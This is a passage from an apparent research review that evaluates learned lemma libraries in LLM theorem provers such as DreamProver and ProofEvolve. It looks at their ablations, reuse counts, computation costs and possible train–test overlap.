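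But the loss was modest. The researchers estimate that with unlimited training the prover would solve 67.1% of the targets with the guide and 65.5% without it, and they treat differences below 1.1 points with caution. The loss was much larger when they also removed the targets from the conjecturer's prompt. The conjecturer still wrote many difficult problems, but the prover did no better than with ordinary reinforcement learning on the targets alone. So showing the conjecturer the targets seems to have mattered more than scoring its problems afterwards.

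The guide also rewards a promising problem immediately, so the problem can earn credit long before the prover solves the target. But Bailey and colleagues wrote the guide's instructions after a long trial run in which they read the conjectures, identified flaws and told the guide to give flawed conjectures lower scores. A prover that has to judge its own lemmas without such help might miss the same flaws.

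## Have learned libraries helped to prove new theorems?

DreamProver and ProofEvolve both prove more theorems with a library built from their own earlier work than without one. DreamProver also decides which lemmas to keep based on their past use, so it is the best evidence so far on using reuse credit to select lemmas. Neither system trains its language model, so how often a lemma is reused has no effect on what the model tends to write next.

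### How DreamProver builds its library

DreamProver alternates between a "wake" stage, in which it proves theorems, and a "sleep" stage, in which it improves its library. The idea comes from DreamCoder. For each area of mathematics, DreamProver started with an empty library and ran five of these cycles, with 100 training theorems in each of the three main areas.

In the wake stage, the program puts the library into the model's prompt and asks for a proof. If that fails, the model writes a sketch, which is a proof with gaps, and turns each gap into a smaller theorem. It then tries to prove the smaller theorems in the same way, splitting them again if necessary, up to three levels deep. The program also checks that the pieces really combine into a proof of the original theorem. The theorems that the model proves directly go on to the sleep stage:

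1. The model describes each theorem in a few sentences, including its area, its difficulty and any famous result that would help to prove it.
2. The program groups theorems with similar descriptions.
3. The model reads each group and proposes general lemmas that could prove its members.
4. The program drops a proposal if its structure isn't close enough to at least one theorem in the group.
5. It also drops proposals that nearly match a lemma already in the library.
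6. The model tries to prove the remaining proposals, and those that pass verification enter the library.

If a group contained a² + 9 ≥ 6a and a² + 25 ≥ 10a, for example, the model could propose L2, the inequality a² + b² ≥ 2ab from the toy library. But the prompt limits how general a lemma can be, because the lemma is supposed to have the same types and number of variables as the group's theorems. The library therefore contains a rearrangement inequality for exactly four pairs of numbers instead of one for any number of pairs.

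DreamProver counts how often each lemma was used in past wake stages and, when the library is full, deletes the least used ones. The libraries stayed below 100 lemmas, few enough to fit in the prompt without a search tool. Lemmas are rewarded for reuse only by being kept in the library. This doesn't encourage the model to pad its proofs with citations, because the model never learns from the count.

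### Results with the same base model

The main comparison is with Hilbert, a system that also splits hard theorems into smaller ones but starts afresh with each theorem. The table shows how many theorems each system proved with GPT-5.3-Codex as its base model:

| Area | Test theorems | Model alone, 32 attempts | Hilbert | DreamProver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inequalities | 154 | 56 | 89 | 104 |
| Number theory | 106 | 15 | 16 | 37 |
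| Combinatorics | 43 | 12 | 17 | 26 |

DreamProver also beat Hilbert in all three areas with two versions of Gemini. The reported average improvement is 61%, but number theory accounts for much of that, because Hilbert proved so few theorems there that a moderate gain more than doubled the total.

Hilbert differs from DreamProver in more than the library. It also uses a specialized prover, Goedel-Prover-V2, and searches for proofs differently. A better test is to change DreamProver's library and keep the rest of the system, which the same paper does for inequalities:

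| Version of DreamProver | 567NEQ (92 theorems) | Two smaller collections (62) | Total (154) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 55 | 49 | 104 |
| One cycle instead of five | 31 | 45 | 76 |
| One cycle, no grouping | 21 | 32 | 53 |
| Search-based library like LEGO-Prover's | 27 | 34 | 61 |
| No library | 23 | 32 | 55 |

The library nearly doubles the number of proofs. Without it, the system does no better than 32 direct attempts by the base model, so writing sketches doesn't seem to help much by itself.

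A bad library, however, is no better than none. When the designers removed the grouping step, the program treated every intermediate theorem separately. In their view, the library became so large that the useful lemmas were hard to find, but they don't give its size. They also don't report repeated runs, so the differences between 53, 55 and 61 may be noise, though the full system's lead is too large to be noise. Kaliszyk and Urban saw a similar effect when they gave their provers every available lemma.

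Repeating the cycle added 28 theorems, 24 of them from 567NEQ, a collection based on a book of difficult inequalities. On the other two collections, one cycle was nearly as good as five. The designers didn't run these comparisons for number theory or combinatorics.

### Most lemmas outside inequalities helped once

One of DreamProver's authors, Xujie Si, also co-wrote the papers that found almost no reuse in LEGO-Prover, and the new paper reports reuse counts for all three main areas. The last column below subtracts each lemma's first use in a test proof:

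| Area | Lemmas stored | Lemmas used in test proofs | Uses | Uses per used lemma | Reuses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inequalities | 41 | 35 | 93 | 2.7 | 58 |
| Number theory | 75 | 29 | 37 | 1.3 | 8 |
| Combinatorics | 39 | 19 | 23 | 1.2 | 4 |

*DreamProver* reports that 58% of its lemmas were "reused" on average, but it uses the looser definition described earlier, which counts a lemma as reused if it appears in just one test proof. At least 21 of the 29 lemmas used in number theory, and at least 15 of the 19 in combinatorics, appeared exactly once. They may also have been used in training, but the table leaves out those uses.

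For inequalities, the reuse is real and far beyond anything in LEGO-Prover's logs. One lemma that earned its place is Titu's lemma for three fractions with positive denominators:

$$\frac{(x+y+z)^2}{a+b+c} \le \frac{x^2}{a} + \frac{y^2}{b} + \frac{z^2}{c}$$

DreamProver cites it twice in its proof of a problem from the 2001 International Mathematical Olympiad. The problem asks for a proof that

$$\frac{a}{\sqrt{a^2+8bc}} + \frac{b}{\sqrt{b^2+8ac}} + \frac{c}{\sqrt{c^2+8ab}} \ge 1$$

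for positive a, b and c. The first citation bounds the sum from below by a single fraction, (a + b + c)² / D, where D is a sum involving the three square roots. The second citation helps to show that D is at most (a + b + c)², so the fraction is at least 1.

In number theory, 29 of the 37 successful proofs used a stored lemma, although hardly any lemma helped twice. If the library made those proofs possible, a lemma can be valuable even if it is used only once in testing. A score based on how much text a lemma saves would give such a lemma no credit.

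### What is in the library

Many of DreamProver's lemmas are famous theorems. The inequality library includes Schur's, Hölder's and Nesbitt's inequalities, and the number theory library includes Fermat's little theorem and the fact that there are infinitely many primes. Others are trivial, such as the statement that equal sets have equal complements. At least one, Pascal's rule for binomial coefficients, copies a Mathlib theorem, as L1 does in the toy library.

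Such copies can still help, because a model that sees a theorem in its prompt doesn't have to remember it or find its name in Mathlib. But the designers didn't test whether a list of 41 well-known inequalities, written by a person or by the model itself without any training theorems, would help as much. If so, the wake and sleep stages would be using a lot of computation to produce a list of standard facts.

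The library also contains Dirichlet's theorem, which states that if a and n have no common factor greater than 1, infinitely many primes leave the same remainder as a when divided by n. One test theorem states that infinitely many primes end in 9, and DreamProver proves it by setting a = 9 and n = 10. However, the printed lemma doesn't exclude n = 0, and with a = 1 and n = 0 it would imply that infinitely many primes equal 1. Lean can't have accepted a complete proof of that, so either the printed lemma is missing a condition or the verification had a gap.

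Other lemmas nearly restate the theorems they help to prove. In combinatorics, one test theorem states that if one r-element set comes before another in dictionary order, their complements come in the opposite order. The library contained this statement for any two sets of equal size. The proof only had to show that both sets have r elements, and it cited a second stored lemma for this. The designers used separate training sets, but they don't describe searching for near-copies between training and test theorems.

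The risk of overlap is greater in machine learning theory, one of two additional areas in which DreamProver was tested. All the problems come from two Lean libraries and were split by the length of their original proofs. DreamProver learned from problems with medium-length proofs and was tested on the 122 with long ones, so problems from the same file could easily end up in both sets. It proved 95 of the 122, compared with 59 for GPT-5.3-Codex alone. One test proof, about gradient descent, consists entirely of a small preparatory step and one citation of a stored inequality.

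In plane geometry, the other additional area, the number of problems proved rose from 36 to 51, with most of the gain in competition problems. Of 19 Olympiad-level problems, GPT-5.3-Codex proved none alone and seven with DreamProver. The model had access to the relevant axioms and theorems when it worked alone. But DreamProver also splits problems into parts, so we can't attribute the whole difference to the library.

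### The cost of building the library

The designers report that DreamProver uses 48% fewer output tokens than Hilbert. This counts only the tokens spent on test theorems. Their appendix lists the training tokens separately, as an average per training theorem over all five cycles, so we can estimate the totals. The table is in millions of output tokens and assumes 100 training theorems per area:

| Area | DreamProver, building the library | DreamProver, test theorems | DreamProver, total | Hilbert |
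|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inequalities | 29 | 79 | 108 | 112 |
| Number theory | 44 | 71 | 115 | 122 |
| Combinatorics | 22 | 14 | 36 | 25 |

Once we include the library, the savings almost disappear for inequalities and number theory, and DreamProver becomes more expensive in combinatorics. The library is a one-time cost, so it would pay for itself with enough theorems. In combinatorics, that would take about 85 test theorems instead of 43. (Even without the training tokens, the averages in the appendix imply savings of 30%, 42% and 45%, which are lower than the 42%, 50% and 53% in the main text.)

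DreamProver still proves more theorems than Hilbert with a similar number of tokens in two of the three areas, whereas LEGO-Prover mostly failed to beat its baseline when both used the same amount of computation. But the version of DreamProver without a library wasn't given extra attempts to make up for the tokens the full version used in training, so the comparison that isolates the library's effect doesn't control for computation.

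*DreamProver* also reports proofs about half as long as Hilbert's. It doesn't specify whether a proof's length includes the proofs of the lemmas it cites.

### A library that grows during the test

ProofEvolve builds its library while it works on the test theorems. It divides each theorem into smaller goals and saves each goal it proves as a lemma, even if it fails to prove the theorem itself.

Before saving a lemma, the program drops any hypotheses that the proof doesn't need. Suppose the prover shows that x² ≤ x in a problem with the hypotheses x ≥ 0, x ≤ 1 and y > 5. The proof doesn't use y > 5, so the stored lemma applies to every x between 0 and 1, whatever y is. This makes lemmas more general without extra work, but it doesn't turn specific numbers into variables, so L3, the inequality a² + 9 ≥ 6a, would keep its 9.

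ProofEvolve doesn't reward reuse, and it never removes lemmas from its library, even unused ones. It chooses which unfinished proof to continue using a score called verified closure, which measures how much of the proof is complete. If a goal splits into four parts and three are proved, the score is 0.75. A prover trained on this score could raise it by splitting off trivial parts, but ProofEvolve's model doesn't train on it.

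With Claude Opus 4.8 as the base model, ProofEvolve solved an average of 57.8% of the problems in three competition sets, compared with 50.5% for LEAP, which shares lemmas only within one problem. On one of these sets, ProofEvolve solved 32 of 60 problems, but only 14 when it was prevented from applying stored lemmas. That restriction also stopped it from reusing lemmas within a single problem, which may account for much of the drop, since LEAP solved 22 of the same 60 problems with only that kind of reuse.

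The synthetic test mentioned earlier separates the two. Its success rate was 19.8% with a growing library and 7.3% with an emptied one, and the difference came only from lemmas that carried over.

But the test favours reuse by design, because its later theorems build on lemmas from earlier ones. The following sequence works in a similar way:

1. a² + b² ≥ 2ab
2. a² + b² + c² ≥ ab + bc + ca
3. (a + b + c)² ≥ 3(ab + bc + ca)

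We get the second inequality by applying the first to each pair of variables, adding the results and dividing by 2. The third follows from the second after we expand the square. A prover that stores each result needs only a short step to reach the next, while a prover with an empty library has to start from the beginning every time. Every lemma in such a sequence has a later use, so the prover doesn't have to guess which ones will matter. The experiment therefore shows that the library works when reusable lemmas exist, but not how often they exist in ordinary mathematics.

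The proofs of ordinary competition problems printed in the ProofEvolve paper contain very little reuse. In tests with smaller open models, the system solved 11 different problems, and only one of the 11 printed proofs is reported to use a lemma from a stored collection of 158. That lemma has the same name as a version of Lucas's theorem in Mathlib, so even this proof may use Mathlib's theorem rather than a stored lemma.

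### Examples instead of citations

The largest library test in *ProofEvolve* is the Lean Workbook study described earlier, which left the stored theorems out of the Lean file so that no proof could cite them by name. The open model Qwen3.5-397B attempted 9,584 theorems once each, and Lean accepted 5,546 of its proofs. For every test theorem, a search tool then selected stored theorems and put them in the prompt with their proofs as worked examples, with instructions to adapt their techniques without copying.

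| Examples in the prompt | Size of library | Theorems proved |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49.5% |
| 8 at random | 5,546 | 49.6% |
| 8 relevant | 1,000 | 52.8% |
| 8 relevant | 5,546 | 53.4% |
| 64 relevant | 5,546 | 54.8% |

These are averages over three runs on 744 theorems, with standard deviations of up to one percentage point. Random proofs didn't help, so the gain from relevant ones comes from their content and not just from a longer prompt. Unlike DreamProver's oversized library, the larger library here did no harm, probably because the search tool passes only the best matches to the model. This suggests that size matters less if the search tool is good.

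The experiment therefore measures soft use. One test theorem bounds a polynomial for x between 0 and 1. A retrieved proof about a different polynomial on the same interval uses the fact that (x − ½)² ≥ 0. The new proof uses this fact too, but first works out the sign of the expression, a step that isn't in the retrieved proof. The model succeeded in two of three runs with relevant examples, in one with random examples and in none without examples. This supports LEGO-Prover's argument that old lemmas are useful as examples, though the study used a different system and complete proofs instead of lemmas.

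The effect is small compared with the random variation between attempts. In the 351 cases mentioned earlier, the model proved a theorem with eight relevant examples but not without any. Since the overall gain over three runs was 3.9 points, there must also have been about 264 cases in which it proved a theorem only without examples. A second attempt without examples would therefore probably have added more proofs than the library did. Building the library took about 13 attempts per test theorem, so the study doesn't show that a library is the best use of that computation.

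### Lemma pools for a single problem

Some of the strongest provers store lemmas without trying to build a lasting library. *Seed-Prover* (2025) describes a system that creates a separate pool of lemmas for each difficult problem. The pool holds every lemma from all attempts at that problem, with its proof, difficulty and dependencies. The prover can search the pool for lemmas relevant to its next attempt or pick out the hardest ones. *Seed-Prover 1.5* (2025) describes a later version that submits one lemma at a time and keeps each accepted lemma available for the rest of the proof.

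A narrow lemma is acceptable in such a pool because it only has to help with one theorem. Even L4, which restates its target, would be useful, since proving it would nearly prove the target. The pool saves the prover from proving the same lemma again in the next attempt, but it provides no evidence that lemmas transfer to new theorems.

*Cost-Efficient Theorem Proving via Agent Orchestration in Program Verification* (2026) adds rules against some of the bad lemmas discussed above. Its prompt tells the model to check the pool first, to reuse or generalize an existing lemma instead of adding a near-duplicate, and not to restate the current goal. Every new lemma must come with a list of the theorems and lemmas it is meant to help prove. These uses are predicted, so they are available immediately, but a model rewarded for them could predict too many.

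Other systems also accumulate results for later use. In *Discovering New Theorems via LLMs with In-Context Proof Learning in Lean* (2025), the prover works on conjectures written by a model and may cite theorems already in its context. In *Divide and Abstract*, Min, Gao and colleagues (2026), including Si and Zhaoyu Li, who also worked on DreamProver, build a library for translating ordinary mathematics into a formal language. Their system first extracts and formalizes common concepts from the whole collection of statements, then uses these definitions to translate each statement piece by piece. They report that this lets smaller models match much larger ones. This result is encouraging evidence for shared definitions, but the system translates statements and doesn't prove them.

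### Does deleting unused lemmas help?

None of these experiments tests DreamProver's deletion rule by itself. Running one cycle instead of five removes any benefit from deletion, but it also removes four rounds of proving and abstraction. The results therefore support the whole process, at least for inequalities, but they don't show how much of the gain comes from crediting lemmas for reuse.

DreamProver deletes the least used lemmas when its library is full, but this rule may have had little effect. The paper doesn't give the exact limit on library size. If it was close to 100, the inequality and combinatorics libraries, which ended with 41 and 39 lemmas, may never have reached it.

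Where the rule does apply, a plain count of past uses favours old lemmas. Suppose one lemma has three uses after four wake stages in the library, and another has two uses after one stage. The rule would delete the newer lemma, although proofs use it more often per stage. Dividing each count by the number of stages would correct this, but the score of a lemma that has been in the library for only one stage would still be very noisy.

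A direct test would fix the library at, say, 40 lemmas and run the same five cycles with different deletion rules. One version would delete the least used lemmas, another would delete lemmas at random, and a third would delete those with the smallest marginal contribution. If random deletion worked just as well on held-out theorems, DreamProver's success would come from abstraction and a short prompt. If deletion by use worked better, that would be the first clear evidence that reuse credit improves a prover's library, though it still wouldn't show the effect of training a model on the same reuse count.
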